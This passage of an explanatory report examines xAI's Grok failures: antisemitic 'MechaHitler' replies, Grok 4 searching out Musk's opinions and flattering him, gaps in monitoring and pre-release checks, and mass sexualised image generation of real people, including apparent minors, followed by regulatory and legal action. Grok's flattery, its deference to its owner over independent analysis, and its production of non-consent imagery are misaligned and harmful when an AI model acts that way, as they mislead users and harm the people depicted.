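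This time xAI blamed old code rather than an employee. It deleted the instructions, retested Grok on simulations of the threads that had triggered the replies, and said it had added monitoring and pre-release checks. In the revised prompt, xAI told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias in the media and on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

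### Does the July explanation hold up?

Some of the evidence fits xAI's explanation. xAI said that the fault affected only the bot on X, and Mowshowitz found no reports of trouble with the private chatbot. If new training had been the sole cause, the private version would probably have misbehaved too, assuming both used the same model. An instruction to match the tone of a thread would also explain why Grok became more extreme as users encouraged it.

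xAI dated the faulty update to late on Monday, but Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* says that Grok's antisemitic tropes came to light at the weekend. The update can't have caused those earlier replies. Mowshowitz also quotes a milder exchange from before the Hitler replies, in which Grok agreed that a particular group put subversive themes into Hollywood films and pointed to Jewish executives. The published "politically incorrect" line is an obvious possible cause of the weekend replies, but xAI did not mention it in its statement. The same line was in the prompt for Grok 4.

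Outside experts doubted that a prompt could be the whole cause. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation than the deleted line. Mowshowitz was confident that the line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Both commented before xAI disclosed the old instructions, so their doubts apply less directly to its final account, but those instructions did not mention Jews or Hitler either. The most likely explanation is that the instructions triggered the replies and that something in Grok's training made it unusually susceptible to them. Musk's remark about the foundation model supports this explanation.

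The published prompts do not settle whether xAI's explanation is correct. xAI says its public repository holds the prompts for both the chat assistant and the @grok bot. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported searching the repository's history for the line about offending the politically correct and not finding it. Its absence is compatible with xAI's account that stray code added the text. It also means that anyone who checked the repository on 8 July would have missed the instructions that xAI later blamed. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the process.

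Of the safeguards xAI promised in May, publishing the prompt worked for the weekend's edit, which reporters spotted on 7 July, before the worst replies. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the code update that night. A review rule for prompt edits may not cover code that adds text to the prompt, so the update could have gone through without breaking the rule. xAI said it normally tests the whole bot before a release, so either this update skipped those tests or the tests missed the problem. Monitoring was slow. By xAI's account, staff noticed the replies in the morning, so the bot ran for at least three more hours before they disabled it.

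On 21 July, sixteen members of Congress from both parties asked Musk which checks xAI had introduced since May and requested an answer by 11 August. xAI is not known to have published one.

### How governments and the Anti-Defamation League responded

The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, called the replies "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", according to DW. On 9 July, Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission confirmed the next day that it was in touch with X, according to Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025). It also summoned xAI to a meeting on 15 July, according to Swindle's *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (2025).

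On 19 September the European Commission sent X a request for information that included questions on the antisemitic replies, according to IT-Online. It opened a formal investigation into Grok in January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) shows that the inquiry also covers whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. X's answer would also be relevant to the failures of 2025.

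On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked a different set of Grok's posts after the authorities said that the chatbot had insulted President Erdoğan, Turkey's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The order affected about 50 posts but did not block the chatbot itself. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) called this the first official censorship of Grok anywhere.

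A planned partnership between xAI and the US federal government fell apart after Grok's replies, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The US military still signed a deal with xAI within about a week of the replies.

### Grok's deference to Musk

Two days after xAI switched off the bot, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison tested this by asking it, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." His *Grok* (2025) describes how the model searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for his posts on the subject, and answered "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the conflict and found that 54 of its 64 citations were about Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*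 (2025).

The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok exceeded the one-word limit and compared the arguments on both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok did not mention Musk when asked about the best type of mango.

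Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt. He guessed that Grok "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. xAI confirmed most of this on 15 July. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. It also disclosed a related fault. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found the previous week's jokes about its predecessor's mistakes, and answered "MechaHitler".

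xAI again fixed the problem by editing the prompt. Willison (2025) recorded a new line that required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. But since no instruction had caused the habit, a new instruction could only suppress it. xAI later acknowledged as much in Grok's published instructions, where it said that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

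Grok showed a cruder kind of deference to Musk in November 2025, shortly after the release of Grok 4.1. The Guardian reported that Grok told users on X that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and ranked among the ten greatest minds in history. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions worded to trick the model. Some users probably did try to trick it once the joke spread, but simply asking which of two men is fitter is hardly adversarial. xAI published no technical account like the one it gave in July.

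### Does running Grok in public make it safer?

In its framework of August 2025, six weeks after the "MechaHitler" replies, xAI argued that Grok's presence on X helps keep it safe. Most people use chatbots in private, where outsiders can't see what goes wrong, but anyone on X can see a bad answer and complain, and xAI can respond quickly. The company called this "an accelerant" for identifying and reducing risks. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar point in July when he called Grok in some ways "the most collectively-supervised AI on the planet".

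Grok's public replies do help people find faults. Users found the February instruction before any journalist or regulator did, and they noticed the strange replies in May and July within hours. A private chatbot might have kept the February instruction for much longer. But in every case people found the fault only after Grok had published the replies, and testing should have found it first. Public attention also doesn't guarantee a quick fix, since the false ballot deadlines stayed up for ten days.

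Public replies also reveal only some kinds of fault, because someone who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to ask for it in a public thread. An unrelated privacy failure exposed some private requests. On 20 August 2025, the date of the framework, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. When a user pressed the "share" button, xAI created a web page that search engines could find, without warning the user. The exposure was a mistake in the product's design rather than the model, but Forbes found that in some of the conversations Grok had explained how to make illegal drugs and bombs.

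xAI also wrote in the framework that it had assessed its models "in real-world settings" and that they did not show high levels of concerning tendencies there. It named untruthfulness and sycophancy, or excessive flattery, as tendencies it was watching for on X. Grok's praise of Musk came three months later.

In January 2026, the Anti-Defamation League ranked Grok last of six leading models at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content, according to OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). The ranking suggests that two years of public use on X had not brought Grok up to the standard of its competitors. It doesn't mean that Grok was still behaving as it had in July, because models can lose marks for failing to challenge hateful claims as well as for making them.

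## How did Grok come to make sexual images of real people, and what followed?

Grok's images have brought xAI more legal trouble than its text. The complaints concern child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images of real people made or shared without their consent). Between August 2024 and December 2025, xAI repeatedly expanded what Grok could do with images, usually with looser limits than its main competitors.

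### From Flux to "spicy" mode

Grok began making images in August 2024. xAI had no image model of its own to offer, so it gave X's paying subscribers Flux, a model from the German start-up Black Forest Labs. Users soon posted pictures of Taylor Swift in lingerie and Kamala Harris with a gun. OpenAI's image generator refused requests that named a public figure, and Google had stopped Gemini from drawing people. Grok had some limit on nudity. The Verge tried many prompts, and Grok refused only one outright, a request for a naked woman. When xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora, that December, TechCrunch got a picture of a bloodied Donald Trump but no nudes.

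In spring 2025 xAI let Grok edit photographs. By May, 404 Media had found men replying to women's pictures on X and asking Grok to undress the women. Grok mostly didn't produce full nudity, but it posted edited pictures of the women in underwear or bikinis under their own posts. xAI therefore had public notice of the problem more than seven months before it became a scandal.

In mid-July 2025, within a week of the "MechaHitler" replies, xAI added animated companions to the Grok app. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime character that stripped to its underwear and talked about sex once a user had built up enough "affection" points. xAI offered it first to subscribers paying $30 a month. The Telegraph pointed out that Apple's app store listed Grok as suitable for ages 12 and up. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group that campaigns against pornography and objects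 to sexual chatbots in general, said that Ani had described itself as a child in a sexual conversation before the group's tester turned on any adult mode.

xAI was not alone in setting poor limits on companions. Reuters reported that August that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had no equivalent of Ani.

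xAI released Grok Imagine in early August 2025. It made still images and turned them into short videos, and one of its presets was called "spicy". xAI's usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but the preset did not reliably prevent them. Jess Weatherbed of The Verge applied it to a picture of Taylor Swift and got a video of Swift topless, though she had not asked for nudity. Users had to enter a year of birth but did not have to prove it. The app would not sexualise children in her test. Competing video generators, Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, had safeguards against nudity and fake videos of celebrities.

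Business Insider spoke to more than 30 current and former xAI staff in September 2025, and 12 said they had come across sexually explicit material, including users' requests for images of child abuse.

In December 2025 xAI opened image generation and editing to all users. Anyone on X could now have Grok alter a stranger's photograph by tagging Grok in a reply, and the result appeared in the same public thread. Users of other "nudify" tools had to find a specialised website and then share the image themselves, while X users could do both in one place. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users, by the company's count.

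### How many images did Grok make?

The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse and that X unsuccessfully sued in 2023. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, out of about 4.6 million in total. These included 23,000 that appeared to show children (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the period as eight days, but the estimate covers eleven, which works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute.

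The sample was large enough that chance adds an error of only about 30,000 images either way to the main figure. The figure for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging from a picture whether someone is under 18 adds a further error that is hard to measure.

The centre's definition of a sexual image matters more than its sampling. It counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual poses or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell which images altered a real person's photograph, who had consented, or whether the original was already revealing. Some of the 3 million were presumably pictures of invented people, or of users who had asked for them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026)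 goes too far in stating that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, because the number is an estimate that could be too high or too low, and a picture of a child in swimwear may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

Other counts are lower. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days from 31 December, out of 4.4 million images in all. It counted only women, which explains part of the difference. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who tracks deepfakes, monitored Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, or roughly 110 a minute. The Times estimate works out to about 140 a minute and the centre's to about 190.

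### What Musk and X did, day by day

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days before that, Grok had posted only about 300,000 images of any kind, by the Times's count. His post may have encouraged the trend, but use of the new editing tool, which was only days old, would probably have grown anyway.

On 2 January a member of xAI's technical staff wrote that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. Reporters who asked the company for comment got an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account repeated this the next day and said that X removed such material, suspended accounts and worked with the police. Grok kept making the images after these warnings to users.

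X introduced the first restriction on 9 January, allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the @grok account. Payment details make abusers easier to trace, but The Verge found that non-subscribers could still edit pictures elsewhere on X and in Grok's own app. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims. Virginia's lawyers later wrote that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable" (quoted in Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

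On 14 January Musk denied knowing of any nude pictures of minors made by Grok and put the number at "literally zero", according to Anadolu Agency's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), which covers a lawsuit by New Mexico, not Mexico. His statement did not address most of the criticism, which concerned images of children in underwear or swimwear. A week earlier, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child abuse material, had said it found topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. The charity relied partly on the word of the people who posted the images, so its finding was strong grounds for an investigation but did not prove Grok's role.

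Later that day X announced that the @grok account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, for any user. X also said its image tool would stop "undressing" real people where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). That left women elsewhere with less protection from the image tool.

Reporters tested the new limits at once. The Guardian found that Grok's separate app still produced videos of real women undressing, and that X let people post them. Reuters ran a larger test, in which nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the person had not agreed. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. Reuters did find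 that the @grok account had stopped filling X with such pictures, so the block worked in public threads, but people could still use the private chatbot to make them.

Gaps seem to have remained in October, when Julie Menin told the New York hearing about the picture she had made with Grok. The picture was of Menin herself, so it is weaker evidence about images made without consent.

### The company's defence

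The company says that users committed the abuse and that it acted when it learned of it. In a statement in November 2026, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" who had broken its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards. According to Silverman, it said that it had promptly tightened those safeguards, that classifiers now check every prompt and every finished image, and that it reports offenders to the police.

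xAI has taken at least one user to court. 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, whom it accuses of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children. AI companies rarely sue their customers, and the suit is consistent with xAI's claim that it pursues abusers.

The defence fits the events of January poorly. Any image generator attracts people who try to defeat its rules, and they are responsible for what they do, but most of these images came from a feature working as xAI had built it, in response to plain requests made in public. "Promptly" is also generous, since X took about two weeks from the start of the surge to block the edits on its own network, and press reports had described the same practice in May 2025.

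Oregon says xAI has sent more than 135,000 reports since 2025 to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for suspected child exploitation, but that fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. Reports from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon treats the rise as evidence of weak safeguards, but it could also reflect better detection, and it includes reports about posts on X that had nothing to do with Grok.

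### Blocks and investigations outside the United States

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both governments objected to sexual deepfakes and to X's reliance on users to report them. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards, and Indonesia restored it conditionally at the start of February. The blocks also cut off ordinary users, but they led the company to respond within weeks, while the European cases have taken much longer.

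Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users, and X met the deadline, according to Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January and promised to treat it "as a matter of the highest priority". After X announced new measures on 14 January, Ofcom called them a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own inquiry.

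On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's handling of illegal content and of users' complaints. It had found that some people could see pornography on X without verifying their age, a problem X had since fixed, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom was then about to decide whether X had broken the law. Early in the case, Ofcom explained that it must first publish a provisional decision and let X respond. It is not known to have done so. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The investigation covers X but not images made in Grok's separate app, because the Act applies only to some kinds of chatbot.

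The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, and the case was still open on 3 December. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service without assessing Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission agrees that Grok was part of X's service or a related system, X will find it hard to justify the omission. The Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if the Commission does not enforce existing ones.

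Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X's use of personal data across the EU, because X has its European base in Dublin. The commission opened an inquiry on 17 February into whether X lawfully processed people's data, including children's, when Grok made the images. No decision is known.

The French case is criminal and most directly threatens Musk himself. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms, and they added the deepfakes to the case after two members of parliament reported them on 2 January, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, as Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk did not attend questioning on 20 April.

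On 7 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Formal investigation comes before any trial and does not imply guilt. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child pornography. Musk had dismissed the case early on as politically motivated. In late August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling in a forthcoming book for him to be placed under formal investigation, according to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026). This suggests that the judges had not yet agreed.

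### American states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Two days later he ordered the company to stop and gave it five days to describe its measures. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites state laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and unfair competition. California is not known to have sued over the images.

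On 23 January, 35 other attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand stronger protections. They did not accuse the company of designing Grok for malicious purposes, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, and most of them had announced no formal investigation. The three states that sued in late 2026 make a much stronger accusation, that xAI deliberately left out safeguards to win users. No court has tested their allegations.

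| State | Filed | Defendants | Main law | Penalties sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 23 November 2026 | SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI companies | Virginia Consumer Protection Act | $2,500 per wilful violation |
| Oregon | 23 November 2026 | SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI companies | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Civil penalties |
| New Mexico | 1 December 2026 | The companies and Musk himself | Unfair Practices Act | $5,000 per wilful violation |

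Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to build Grok's appeal on sexual content and that for the companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Its most concrete evidence is Grok's published system prompt. According to Rankin, the state says that xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Some teenagers are 18 or 19, but the second instruction is a strange one to give a system that makes sexual images. Virginia also calls X's January assurances misleading because Grok's separate app and website could still make the pictures.

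In a similar case, Oregon alleges that xAI did too little adversarial testing before release, filtered prompts and images inadequately, and lacked independent evaluation. It also alleges that X's "zero tolerance" policy on child exploitation misled consumers. Both states rely heavily on press investigations, so their complaints shouldn't count as independent confirmation of what reporters found.

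New Mexico makes the strongest allegations about what the company knew. It alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok tended to make such material, even unprompted, and that managers dismissed or ignored them, according to Faisal (2026), in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*. The state's announcement does not date those warnings, as Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) noted. A warning from before December 2025 would undercut the claim that the company acted promptly, while one from mid-January would add little. New Mexico also says that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of its residents, some of them children, and that xAI trained the model on photographs from X without permission. Its other claims include public nuisance and exploiting children's data.

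All three states chose consumer protection law, which lets them challenge the company's own promises and design choices. Section 230, a federal law, usually shields platforms from liability for what their users post. It is a weaker defence here because Grok produced the images itself, but American courts have not settled how the law applies to AI output. The size of any penalty would depend on what a court counts as one violation, and Virginia has left the number of violations to be proved at trial.

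### Private lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She says Grok kept making sexual images of her after she objected, including one based on a photograph of her at 14. xAI countersued in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. Later that month, a woman from South Carolina filed a proposed class action in California on behalf of people whom Grok had undressed in images. Neither case is known to have reached trial.

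Other plaintiffs have since gone further, accusing xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails", according to Vergnolle. The training claim is more serious because, if true, it would mean that xAI itself had handled illegal images and could not blame its users for that.
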